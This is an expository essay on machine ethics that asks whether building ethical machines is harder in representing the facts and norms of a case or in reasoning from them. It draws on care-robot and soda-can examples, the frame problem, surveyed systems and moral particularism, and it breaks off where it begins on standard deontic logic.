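# Representation or inference: where the difficulty lies in building machine ethics systems

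## Facts, norms and inference rules in a machine ethics system

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that tries to make machines reach and act on acceptable moral judgements. It studies what machines themselves do, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) call the machines the field hopes to build "artificial moral agents", meaning machines that take moral considerations into account when they judge or act. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They postpone the question of whether such a machine would be a moral agent in the full philosophical sense, because engineers can work on acceptable behaviour without an answer.

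Most designs combine a representation, which states the facts of a case and the norms that might apply to it, with a set of inference rules, which determine what conclusions the system may draw from those statements. Designers disagree about which part is harder to get right. Some think nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the facts and norms into the machine in the right form, after which the reasoning is routine. Others think systems fail in the reasoning, even when nobody disputes the facts and norms. Another view is that the question is badly put, because nobody can describe a case properly without having already done much of the moral reasoning.

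The dispute only makes sense for explicit ethical agents, one of four kinds of machine that Moor (2007) distinguishes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built in by its designers, such as a cash machine, which has to pay out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Moor recommended explicit agents as the field's model case. Unlike a cash machine, an explicit agent contains norms that someone could read, question or replace, so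 when it goes wrong one can ask whether the facts, the norms or the reasoning were at fault.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, went looking for what researchers had actually built. They searched eight library databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Logical reasoning was the commonest technique; only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on machine learning. About 36% of the machines took their cases as logical formulas, 30% as some form of language, 21% as numbers and 34% as real or simulated sensor data, with a few taking more than one kind. Only 27% processed their input automatically. In roughly three machines out of four, then, a person first had to put the case into a form the program could use. Over half the papers offered no evaluation of the system, or only an informal one such as a worked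 scenario. (The newest machines in the survey date from 2018, so it leaves out the large language models that now take a case in ordinary prose.)

### A resident refuses her tablet

Care robots are a common example in this literature. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, explained in Scientific American that they gave a robot an ethical principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. According to AZoRobotics, the robot accepts a refusal when skipping the dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller. If the drug is essential, the robot may insist or report the refusal to a human overseer.

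In later slides, Anderson and Anderson (2017) list ten conditions that an eldercare robot can perceive, such as "refused medication", and score six possible actions against seven duties. In their worked example, reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments, while every other action scores −1. The principle selects reminding the patient even though it scores −1 on both staying ready and the patient's good. Notifying an overseer scores −2 on respect for autonomy.

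Suppose a resident of a care home refuses her evening tablet. The tablet controls her epilepsy, and missing a dose could cause a seizure. The robot has to reach a verdict in four steps.

The first is sensing. A microphone picks up "no, take it away", and a scanner reads the code on the pack.

Next the system writes a case description, the statement of the situation that it will hand to the moral reasoner. Two statements will do: the resident refuses the tablet, and the tablet is dangerous to skip. No sensor delivers the second one. The program has to look the drug up in its knowledge base, the stored facts and norms from which it reasons. It also has to leave things out. The colour of the cup can go; the resident's tone of voice perhaps should not, if she sounds confused. (Choosing what to ignore is an old trouble in artificial intelligence and a relative of the frame problem, the problem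 of how a reasoner can tell what a change leaves unaffected without checking everything.)

The third step is selecting norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. They asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named were specific to one scene. A robot that compared every action it considered with every stored norm could soon face more comparisons than it can compute, so it needs a way to narrow the list. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot can either identify its context and load the norms for it, or let individual features, such as a chair or somebody else's phone, activate their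 own norms without identifying the context as a whole.

Norms come in three basic types. An agent must do what is obligatory and must not do what is prohibited, and a permission leaves the act open. Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, usually starts from obligation, writes "A is obligatory" as O(A), and defines the other two from it:

- A is prohibited when O(not-A) holds.
- A is permitted when O(not-A) does not hold.

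"Not obligatory" is much weaker than "prohibited". The robot has no duty to wish the resident good night, but it may still do so. Ordinary speech makes finer distinctions, since people treat "frowned upon" as milder than "forbidden". Malle and colleagues would therefore replace the three categories with a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed).

An inference rule specifies which conclusions a reasoner may draw from given statements. The most familiar one is modus ponens, which allows a reasoner to conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Norms are easy to confuse with inference rules because they often contain an "if" as well. "If a resident refuses a medicine, tell nobody" is a norm about care homes and belongs in the knowledge base, whereas modus ponens works the same way for care homes, chess and tax law.

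Written out, a correct run looks like this:

1. The resident refuses the tablet. (description)
2. The tablet is dangerous to skip. (description)
3. If a resident refuses a medicine, telling anyone is prohibited, unless a more specific norm applies. (norm)
4. If a resident refuses a medicine that is dangerous to skip, telling the nurse is obligatory. (norm)
5. Telling the nurse is obligatory. (from 1, 2 and 4, by modus ponens)

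Line 3 is a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion holds unless an exception is shown. Line 4 supplies the exception, so the prohibition drops out and line 5 stands as the verdict. In symbols, with D for the description, N for the selected norms, R for the inference rules and v for the verdict:

D ∪ N ⊢_R v

This reads: v follows from the description and the norms, taken together, by steps that R allows.

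Inference rules are easy to overlook, but they can change a machine ethics system's verdict by themselves. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe a robot whose patient is in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must not give any without a remote supervisor's permission, and the connection is down. From two norms, the fact that the robot has no permission and the observation that the patient is in pain, they use modus ponens twice to derive that the robot is obliged both to give the drug and not to give it. They then add Kant's principle that whatever is obligatory must be possible. The robot cannot get permission, so its duty to get it lapses, and Scheutz and Malle let the ban on acting without permission lapse too. The robot may now relieve the pain, although the facts and the norms of care have not changed. The second lapse seems to be an extra step, because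 the robot could have withheld the drug all along, so Kant's principle alone does not remove the duty to withhold it. Deontic logic has many paradoxes in which rules that look harmless lead to conclusions nobody would accept.

### Four faults with the same result

If the robot in the epilepsy tablet example tells nobody and rolls away, it has reached the wrong verdict. Any of the four steps could have produced that error.

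The scanner may have read the code of a painkiller in the next compartment. Every later step then runs perfectly, on the wrong drug.

Alternatively, suppose the scanner worked and the description contains only "the resident refuses a tablet". This is true but leaves out line 2, so the condition in line 4 is never met and only the general norm about refusals applies.

Even if the description is complete, the search through the knowledge base may return only the general norm, perhaps because someone filed the other norm under emergencies.

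Alternatively, the reasoner has both statements and both norms, checks the norms in the order they are stored, and stops at the first one that applies.

A nurse who finds out the next morning cannot tell these faults apart, because she knows only that the robot stayed silent. This is one reason to look at more than verdicts. Moor proposed judging robots mainly by the justifications they give for their decisions, which he thought the most convincing evidence of competence. A justification that listed its facts and norms would expose at least the second and third faults. Only about 35% of the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed gave any explanation of their output. Right verdicts can also mislead. A robot might always omit the danger from its descriptions, while its faulty reasoner reports every refusal to the nurse. It would be right to report the refused epilepsy tablet, but only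 because the two mistakes cancel out.

Most faults are easy to classify as faults of representation or inference. An incomplete description is a fault of representation. A misread code has the same effect, because it puts a false statement in the description, though the remedy is a better scanner, which has little to do with ethics. Stopping at the first norm that fits is a fault of inference. Faults in selecting norms are harder to classify. If the norm about dangerous refusals was never in the knowledge base, the fault lies in the representation, but if it was there and the search missed it, the fault could equally lie in the reasoning. Even the preference for the more specific norm can belong to either category, because a programmer can build it into the reasoner or write it as another norm. Anyone who wants to count errors of each kind has to settle these cases first, because the counts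 depend on how they are classified.

### Normative competence

A robot that reliably gets such cases right, and for the right reasons, has some normative competence, the ability to recognise which norms apply to a situation and to judge or act correctly by them. This definition covers both sides of the dispute, since recognising the norms depends heavily on how the system represents the case, and judging by them is inference.

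Roboticists use similar terms. In an interview with Stacey (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle said that people normally take moral competence to mean doing the right thing, and that a morally competent robot would also know its community's norms, guide its behaviour by them, notice and evaluate other people's violations, and have a vocabulary for talking about violations, including its own. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, group much the same capacities into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. The "norm competence" in Malle's 2019 paper with Bello and Scheutz is narrower and mostly concerns how an agent represents, activates and learns norms.

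Philosophers came to the idea from the theory of responsibility. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to share his father's values and acts on them wholeheartedly. Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She says he lacks sanity, which on her account includes the ability to tell right from wrong. Other philosophers call this ability normative competence.

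Wolf's standard is stricter than the roboticists' in one respect, because it requires that the agent be able to recognise the right values. The definition of normative competence used for machines omits this requirement, and its "correctly" means only correctly by the norms in question. JoJo may know the norms of his father's court perfectly and apply them without error, and by the community-based definition of a norm he could count as competent.

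### The knowledge principle

The question of whether a system's power comes from what it knows or how it reasons is older than machine ethics. Early artificial intelligence researchers put much of their hope in general methods of search and deduction. Edward Feigenbaum, who worked at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data, concluded in the 1970s that a program's performance depends mainly on the amount and quality of its knowledge about the task. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, was a good example. Its method of inference was simple, and its strength came from several hundred rules taken from medical specialists. Researchers could replace those rules with rules for another field, keep the same inference engine, and get a working adviser in that field.

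Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat later named this claim the knowledge principle. Lenat acted on it in 1984 by starting Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand on a very large scale. Machine ethics systems lack this knowledge too. Moor thought that computers' lack of it was "probably the most serious objection" to robot ethics, more serious than their lack of consciousness or free will.

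The principle supports the representation side less than it may seem to. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted methods and heuristics as knowledge, along with facts and concepts, so their definition of knowledge already included part of what a machine ethicist would call inference. An expert system for infections also does not have to deal with norms that conflict and override one another. For moral reasoning, the history makes it reasonable to look at representation first, but it supports little beyond that.

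### How many errors would remain?

It is better to ask how many errors would remain if one part of the system were perfect than to ask which part is harder, because the second question is too vague to test.

In an invented example, a care robot gives 30 wrong verdicts in 100 cases. Only the representation is at fault in 15 of them, only the inference in 5, and both in 10. A perfect representation would leave 15 errors and perfect inference would leave 25, so representation is the main difficulty for this robot. But the 10 cases with both faults would stay wrong if only one part were fixed, and if most of the errors were of this kind, it would be hard to call either part the main difficulty. Where two mistakes cancel out, fixing only one turns a right verdict into a wrong one. Counting errors also doesn't measure the work needed to fix them, since a single bug in a reasoner might cause half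 of all the errors and take an afternoon to fix.

Engineers can get such figures by component substitution, in which they replace one part of a system with a correct hand-made version and see how many errors disappear. Much of machine ethics has, loosely speaking, been running half of this experiment for years. When researchers prepare a program's input by hand, they do some or all of the describing, and the program's success shows only that it can handle what is left. The other half would be to run the program on the same cases with its own descriptions, which three quarters of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues could not have done unaided. Those systems' results therefore cannot show whether describing a case is harder than the rest of the task.

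None of this addresses which norms are correct. Allen and colleagues treated choosing a machine's values and implementing them as separate problems. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* draws a similar distinction. It defines a norm as a judgement of some behaviour, possibly relative to a context, and morality as objective norms, which may condemn the norms of a whole society. Someone might well hold that an adult who understands the risk of a seizure may skip her tablet in private, and that the care home's rule about telling the nurse is bad. If so, the home should change its rule. The robot that told the nurse still made no error of the kind to be counted, because its verdict followed from the home's norms and the facts.

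Counting errors requires a standard for the correct verdict, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find a problem with every candidate. Lay opinion varies between cultures and has endorsed slavery, experts in ethics disagree on fundamentals, and the law does not cover most everyday morality. Tolmeijer and colleagues also observe that laypeople and experts largely agree on adequate behaviour in many ordinary situations. Tests of representation and inference can use these situations, because few people would dispute the norms and a wrong verdict would point to a fault in the machine.

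## The case that representation is the main difficulty

A robot with a flawless moral reasoner can still act wrongly, because it may reason validly from a false description of the case. Briggs (2012) makes this criticism of the whole field in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. Researchers had proposed deontic logic, neural networks and several ethical theories as ways for a machine to reach moral verdicts. All the systems he discusses depended on the machine already having answers to questions such as "is that soldier surrendering?". A robot would have to work out those answers from camera images and background knowledge, and could get them wrong.

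The argument is component substitution carried out in thought. Briggs puts a perfect reasoner into the robot and looks at the errors that remain.

### A robot with one rule

Briggs chose a rule so simple that anyone could program a perfect reasoner for it, so that any failure would have to come from something other than the reasoning. Under the rule, it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to your operator. The robot stands in a room with towers of several colours, and its knowledge base lists who owns the cans of each colour. The red tower belongs to somebody who is absent, and the rest belong to the operator. Briggs describes a series of imagined designs, each of which repairs the one before, and reports no experiment.

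The first design, M1, takes high-level commands such as "knock down the red tower" as well as plain movement commands. It refuses the direct order, but when the operator steers it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans. M1's description of the case does not connect going straight with knocking down the tower, so the rule never applies.

A programmer can add the missing statement that going straight with a tower directly ahead destroys the tower. But that statement doesn't cover every case, since the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. Every new ability gives the programmer more cases to cover. A robot that can throw things can hit the red tower from across the room, and once it can repaint cans, their colour no longer shows who owns them.

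Even if the programmer has dealt with all that, the operator can still deceive the robot by talking to it. Most dialogue systems assume a cooperative speaker who does not say what he believes to be false. Briggs calls the design that makes this assumption GI-1, for "gullible idiot". The operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is faulty and that the tower ahead is really green, and GI-1 knocks the red tower down. GI-2 can test its own sensors and relies on them over what people say, so this lie fails. The operator then says that the red tower's former owner has told him he can have it. No sensor reading contradicts this, so GI-2 knocks the tower down.

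The next fix makes the robot disbelieve everything the operator says once he has ordered something unethical. This stops a dishonest operator from deceiving the robot, but it also prevents an honest user who forgot which tower was which from explaining the mistake.

Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish intentional from unintentional wrongdoing. It needs to know whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his command would destroy the tower, and whether he still wants the command carried out. It could ask him, for example by answering "go straight" with a warning that this would knock down the red tower. An honest operator will then apologise and stop, but a dishonest one will lie again. The robot therefore has to judge a person's honesty partly from what that same person says. Briggs offers no full solution and concludes that the problems of machine ethics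 are the old general problems of artificial intelligence.

These failures could also support the view that inference is the main difficulty. Briggs himself says that M1 lacked the "inference rules" to work out the consequences of its movements, and finding out what an operator intends is surely a kind of reasoning.

Part of this objection rests on vocabulary. "If a tower is directly ahead, going straight destroys it" contains an "if", like the care home's norms, but it is a statement about towers and belongs in the knowledge base. M1 could have had modus ponens and still driven into the cans, because it lacked a premise. The ownership lie is harder to explain this way, since no single missing fact accounts for GI-2's error. GI-2 should have compared the claim with the operator's recent conduct (he had tried to destroy the tower several times in the last few minutes) and inferred the best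 explanation for his making it. That task is difficult, and it is inference under any definition.

Briggs's point still holds because this inference happens before the moral reasoner starts. Its conclusion, that the operator does not own the tower, is one line of the case description. If GI-2 receives a correct description, it refuses the order. A better moral reasoner would not help, since GI-2's is already perfect. The claim that representation is the main difficulty is therefore defensible only if it means that producing the description, which can itself require hard reasoning, is harder than getting from the description and the norms to a verdict.

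The soda can example also cannot show how often bad descriptions cause a robot to act wrongly. The robot had only one rule, so its reasoner had no conflict to resolve and no opportunity to fail. The example shows that bad descriptions are enough to make a robot act wrongly, but a robot with forty conflicting rules might also do so for many other reasons.

### The frame problem

M1's programmer has run into the frame problem, which Dennett (1984) illustrates in *Cognitive Wheels* with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out to get the battery. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change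 the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when its bomb explodes.

The term "frame problem" covers a narrow problem and a broad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces the narrow one to 1969 work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to describe in logic what actions change without adding a great many formulas about what they leave alone. Suppose a program's axioms state only that moving a block puts it in a new place. The program cannot deduce from them that a blue block is still blue after the move. The programmer has to add an axiom that moving preserves colour, and others for lifting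 and giving away. With 50 kinds of action and 200 properties, that comes to as many as 10,000 axioms. An axiom that blue things always stay blue is false if the robot can paint. Assuming that an action changes only what its definition mentions also fails. In Dennett's example, a program making this assumption would predict that when it carries a plate to the table, the sliced turkey on the plate stays in the kitchen.

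Logicians have since largely solved the narrow problem. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed how to write a single formula for each property that lists everything that can change it, which reduces the 10,000 axioms to about 200.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the broad problem as explaining how a system can think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in its context. Dennett shows that more knowledge does not remove the problem. He supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time.

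Adding axioms about relevance does not help either. Dennett, drawing on Marvin Minsky, explains that in classical logic a new axiom can add conclusions but never remove them. A program with axioms about relevance would still prove every useless theorem it proved before, plus new theorems stating that those were irrelevant. This is one reason researchers turned to non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. The care home's defeasible rule about refusals already depends on such a logic.

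Those who consider representation the main difficulty often cite the frame problem, but it supports only the narrow claim that describing a case well is hard. It gives little support to the idea that knowledge matters more than reasoning. Dennett does say that the problem concerns how to represent knowledge "so it can be used", but non-monotonic logic, one response to the problem, changes the rules of inference, and finding the right fact in time is a matter of search.

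Briggs points out that in moral cases a malicious operator may deliberately look for gaps between what a robot's movements can cause and what the robot can derive. If its designers try to close every gap, the robot ends up like R1D1. A robotic weapon, for example, might still be working through millions of ways its operators could misuse it while an enemy attacks. Briggs worries that people who commission such machines would then prefer to leave the ethics out. He mentions two safeguards by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, though neither would enable M1 to derive that going straight destroys the tower. One is a human override that records who used it, and the other is a simulated "guilt" level that makes a robot more cautious after it has acted unethically.

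Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a more general version of this problem. They separate moral breadth, the range of beings an agent treats as morally relevant, from moral depth, the amount of inference it needs to evaluate how those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one against the other. If they are right, a robot that widens its description to be safe has less capacity left for reasoning, and improving the representation alone may lead to worse verdicts.

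Cognitive science often treats thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules a programmer could write down, and the frame problem has persistently troubled this approach. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that the problem's lessons favour the view that no set of exceptionless principles captures the whole of morality, and that people can master morality without one. If they are right, nobody could ever finish writing the norms for a machine with a hand-written knowledge base.

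Their conclusion does not follow from the psychology alone. Utilitarianism has a single principle without exceptions, that one should do whatever produces the most well-being, and it might be true even if nobody reasons that way. But its truth would not help a designer much, because a machine that applied the principle would need to work out the consequences of each option for everyone. It would face the same problem as R1D1, which spent its time deducing irrelevant consequences, such as how many times the wheels would turn.

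### What the working systems were given

Thought experiments aside, one can look at the machines that researchers actually built and ask where their facts came from. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, went through the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics. They call the work of turning raw information into statements about the case "evidential reasoning". Their descriptions of the systems come out like this:

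| System | How it decides | Where it got its facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor for weapons | Vetoes a lethal action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet | The scenario supplied them at the start |
| Ethical governor for care | Uses rules to choose a spoken remark or a gesture | Cues such as raised voices |
| GenEth | Compares two actions by their scores on ethical features | People wrote the first scenarios by hand |
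| Ethical consequence engines | Simulate the options and score the danger in each | Simulation, with simplified assumptions about where people and robots are heading |
| ETHAN | Ranks plans by the principles they violate | A planner labelled each plan with the principles it affected |

Dennis and Fisher found that the published case studies for the governors, GenEth, and ETHAN either used very simple evidential reasoning or relied on an oracle, an outside source that supplies the right statements in the right form. They considered evidential reasoning under-explored even for such a young field.

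The weapons governor that Arkin and colleagues built at Georgia Tech is the clearest example. It sits between a weapon's planning system and the weapon. When the planner proposes lethal action, the governor collects information about the situation in logical form and tests the proposal against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the proposal passes, the governor searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. Arkin and colleagues state that their work assumes "accurate target discrimination" is achievable despite the fog of war, so their test scenarios supplied the target's identity as input.

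That assumption covers most of what a soldier would find difficult. The law forbids attacking people who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and applying this rule takes one step of modus ponens. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, argues that robots will struggle to recognise surrender, because it is hard to build an accurate model of the world from a robot's sensors and because the meaning of the signals depends on context. A man with raised hands may be surrendering, or waving to a friend behind the robot. Arkin told Robohub that much of his group's work used ordinary first-order logic, which "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

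ETHAN comes even closer to Briggs's imaginary robot. It chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft in an emergency, when every option may break some rule. Its developers used model checking, which searches all the states a program can reach, to verify that ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle only if the alternatives were worse under its stated policy. So a moral reasoner that is provably correct by its own norms already exists, at least on this small scale. But the proof assumes that the planner's labels are accurate. If the planner doesn't label a field as having people in it, ETHAN can choose to land there and the choice will still be consistent with the proof.

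Researchers can leave out part of a problem because it is hard, or because they think it is somebody else's job. Computer vision has its own laboratories, so a logician who relies on an oracle may just be dividing the labour sensibly. Dennis and Fisher also list many difficulties with reasoning: ethical features conflict, some decisions have to be made within a fraction of a second, and the rules become intricate enough for programmers to get them wrong. In one fairly simple case study with a care robot, the principle divided the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions. The survey does establish that these systems' successes were in reasoning, as were those of most of the machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed.

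Consequence engines predict collisions by simulating movement, which works well for physical safety. Dennis and Fisher point out in their survey that such a simulation does not help to establish risks to a person's autonomy, and is unlikely to be enough for privacy within a family or among health workers. A system that dealt with all of these would need a different method of gathering evidence for each, and their proposed design has a separate evidential reasoner for every ethical feature. This favours the representation side, because the reasoner that weighs the features could stay much the same while the work of finding the facts would grow with every value added.

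### If the machine knew everything

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) write in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* that the task of machine ethics would become "quite simple" if a machine had full knowledge of the world, but that such knowledge is impossible in practice.

Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients in separate rooms and has a limited battery. When a patient calls, the robot can respond or recharge. It does not know what the patient wants, which could be anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The designers withhold this information on purpose, because patients who could state a priority might always claim the highest one. The robot knows only how probable each task is.

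Baum and colleagues treat a moral principle as a function that takes a complete state of the world, ω, and returns the set of options that the principle permits there. The principles have a ranking, and only the highest-ranked ones that apply in ω count. An option is permissible if all of those permit it:

Perm(ω) = ⋂ Perm_ψ(ω), for every top-ranked principle ψ that applies in ω

The hospital robot ends up with a short set of rules. If the task has high priority, the robot must answer. If the priority is low and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charger, it must recharge. Otherwise it may do either. An ordinary planner then picks the permitted option with the highest expected utility, breaking ties at random.

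The procedure is "quite simple" because of what the framework assumes. It assumes that a finite list of variables describes the world completely, so somebody has already decided what can matter. It also assumes that people have chosen, justified and ranked the principles before the robot starts. If two principles of equal rank permit no option in common, the robot has nothing it may do. Baum and colleagues set such dilemmas aside, although someone who thinks inference is the main difficulty would expect it to come from conflicts between norms.

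They also concede that applying the principles might require knowledge of how each action will turn out. Chess is hard even though the player has complete rules and complete information about the board, because the player must search through what could happen next. A principle that forbids actions leading to avoidable deaths could be hard to apply for the same reason, unless "full knowledge" already includes the future. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) finds that most research on morality also assumes known outcomes, presenting single choices such as a trolley problem in which one person will certainly die if the trolley changes track. A driver's choices, however, come in several layers and have uncertain outcomes. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes the question of how much computation moral problems demand as "largely unexplored".

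When the robot's knowledge is incomplete, Baum and colleagues have it consider every state of the world compatible with what it knows. For each state, it builds an argument from each principle that applies, then weighs the arguments by the probability of the state and the importance of the principle. If three requests are waiting and each could turn out to be any of ten tasks, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases to consider. The robot needs this much inference only because it lacks facts. Three true statements about what the patients want would reduce the thousand cases to one. The best lesson for the representation side seems to be that a good deal of hard moral reasoning is reasoning about what the facts might be.

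### Moral perception

Some moral philosophers reached a similar view by thinking about people. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who finds her son's wife unpolished and tiresomely juvenile but behaves perfectly towards her throughout. Suspecting herself of snobbery and jealousy, the mother-in-law makes an effort to look again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law has done something morally important, although she has made no choice and her conduct has not changed. People choose only among the options they see, and for Murdoch being moral is mostly a matter of learning to see other people justly.

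Lawrence Blum made the point about action in *Moral Perception and Particularity*, a 1991 article. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman stands near them holding two full shopping bags. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable, while John sees only a woman standing with bags. He may well accept the principle that people should relieve others' discomfort when they can easily do so, and he may be perfectly able to apply it, but it doesn't occur to him that it applies here. His view of the situation is incomplete, like the care robot's description.

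In another of Blum's cases, Tim, a white man, waits for a taxi near a black woman and her child. A taxi drives past them and stops for him. He feels relieved and gets in. He might realize only on reflection that the driver probably passed the woman over because of her race.

John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the most radical argument of this group. McDowell holds that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that nobody can write down what she knows as a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would be plainly wrong in some cases. The care home's norms might fail in this way: the robot should tell the nurse about a dangerous refusal, unless the resident's doctor sent a message this morning stopping the drug, unless that message was meant for the resident next door, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia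 of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives this pattern of exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, as the chief motive for particularism, the view that principles do not determine the moral status of actions at all.

If McDowell is right, a hand-written knowledge base will always be missing something, and better inference will not supply it. How much this matters depends on the machine. A robot that only hands out medicines may meet so few kinds of situation that its designers can list nearly all the exceptions. But in *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow doubts that anyone could specify beforehand how a general-purpose system should decide across the wide range of situations it would meet. McDowell's argument also applies only to written codes. People learn kindness largely from examples, and he gives no reason to think that a machine that learned from examples would need a code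 either.

McDowell's view supports this position in some ways but raises another problem for it. He thinks that seeing a situation properly already includes seeing what it calls for, so the kind person does not first perceive neutral facts and then judge them. That would leave a separate moral reasoner with nothing to do, but it would also mean that the "description" to which others credit the hard work already contains moral judgment.

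### Thick terms in the description

Bernard Williams made the phrase "thick concept" familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A thick term, such as "murder" or "betrayal", both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin one, such as "wrong", only evaluates. Suppose a case description includes "the nurse deceived the resident", and the knowledge base contains the norm "deceiving residents is prohibited". The verdict follows by one use of modus ponens, so inference looks trivial and description looks like the hard part. But if the nurse actually said "here's your usual pill" and didn't mention a new dose, whoever wrote "deceived" had to decide whether that was deceit or tact. That decision is a moral judgement, even if it is classed as representation.

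The same thing happens in the systems described above. The filter for the hospital robot takes "high priority" as an input, so somebody has already judged that resuscitation matters more than a glass of water. The care robot's principle in Dennis and Fisher's survey used scores for how much "good" an action does and for readiness, which mostly meant battery charge. Even in the soda can example, whether a tower belongs to the operator depends on norms about property, and GI-2 cannot evaluate the story about the former owner without some standard for whether a spoken promise is enough to give a tower away.

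A designer can try to avoid the problem by allowing only neutral facts in the description and adding definitions to the knowledge base. Lawyers have done this for centuries, with partial success. English law defines murder, roughly, as unlawful killing with the intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. The word "unlawful" partly excludes self-defence, but self-defence requires force that was reasonable in the circumstances, and "reasonable" is itself an evaluative term. McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that we should expect this, because somebody who could not grasp the evaluative point of a thick term would be unable to predict how its users would apply it to new cases. He concluded that no neutral definition would pick out the right cases. R. M. Hare held instead that one can always separate what such a word describes from the attitude it expresses,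 and philosophers still disagree about this.

Some errors can be counted as failures of representation without agreement on where representation ends and inference begins. Everyone can accept that a robot has failed at representation if it misreads the colour of a tower or the code on a packet of tablets. M1's ignorance of what happens when it goes straight is also a failure of this kind, as are most failures to recognise surrender. When a system wrongly describes a remark as deceitful or an attack as proportionate, counting the error as one of representation is a choice about classification, and the case for representation looks stronger the more such errors it includes. Blum's examples include both kinds of error. John overlooks an ordinary fact, which a camera might pick up from the woman's posture. Tim saw the taxi pass the woman and her child and stop for him, and he could have reported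 all of it accurately while still missing the injustice.

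## The case that inference is the main difficulty

Briggs imagined a robot with a perfect moral reasoner and a faulty description of its situation. We can also imagine the opposite, a machine that has a true and complete description of the case and undisputed norms but still reasons its way into failure. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963. It consists of four short sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours. A machine that reasons from them in the simplest logic of obligation will derive a contradiction. The example matters most to designers who want a machine to prove that an action is acceptable before performing it.

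### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove, in a deontic logic that people have selected, that the action is permissible. They prefer proof to testing because a robot may pass every test and still misbehave in the next case.

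Human overseers first choose an ethical code. It may be utilitarian, Kantian, or a blend, such as a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a stricter rule for mercy killing. Logicians translate the code into formulas. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events, and facts about the setting, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then searches for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. If it cannot settle the question, the robot stops and people take over.

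Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with two robots in an intensive care unit. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The overseers compare four candidate codes, and only the one that requires both robots to refrain guarantees that neither does harm. The proofs are easy because the code lists what each robot must do and the example assumes that the robots do it.

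That assumption hides what Bringsjord and colleagues present as the first threat to their own programme. Even if the robots never violate a duty, the people working with them will, and the robots must reason about what to do next. The logic most often used to show why this is hard is standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest modal logic of obligation. It has three kinds of axiom:

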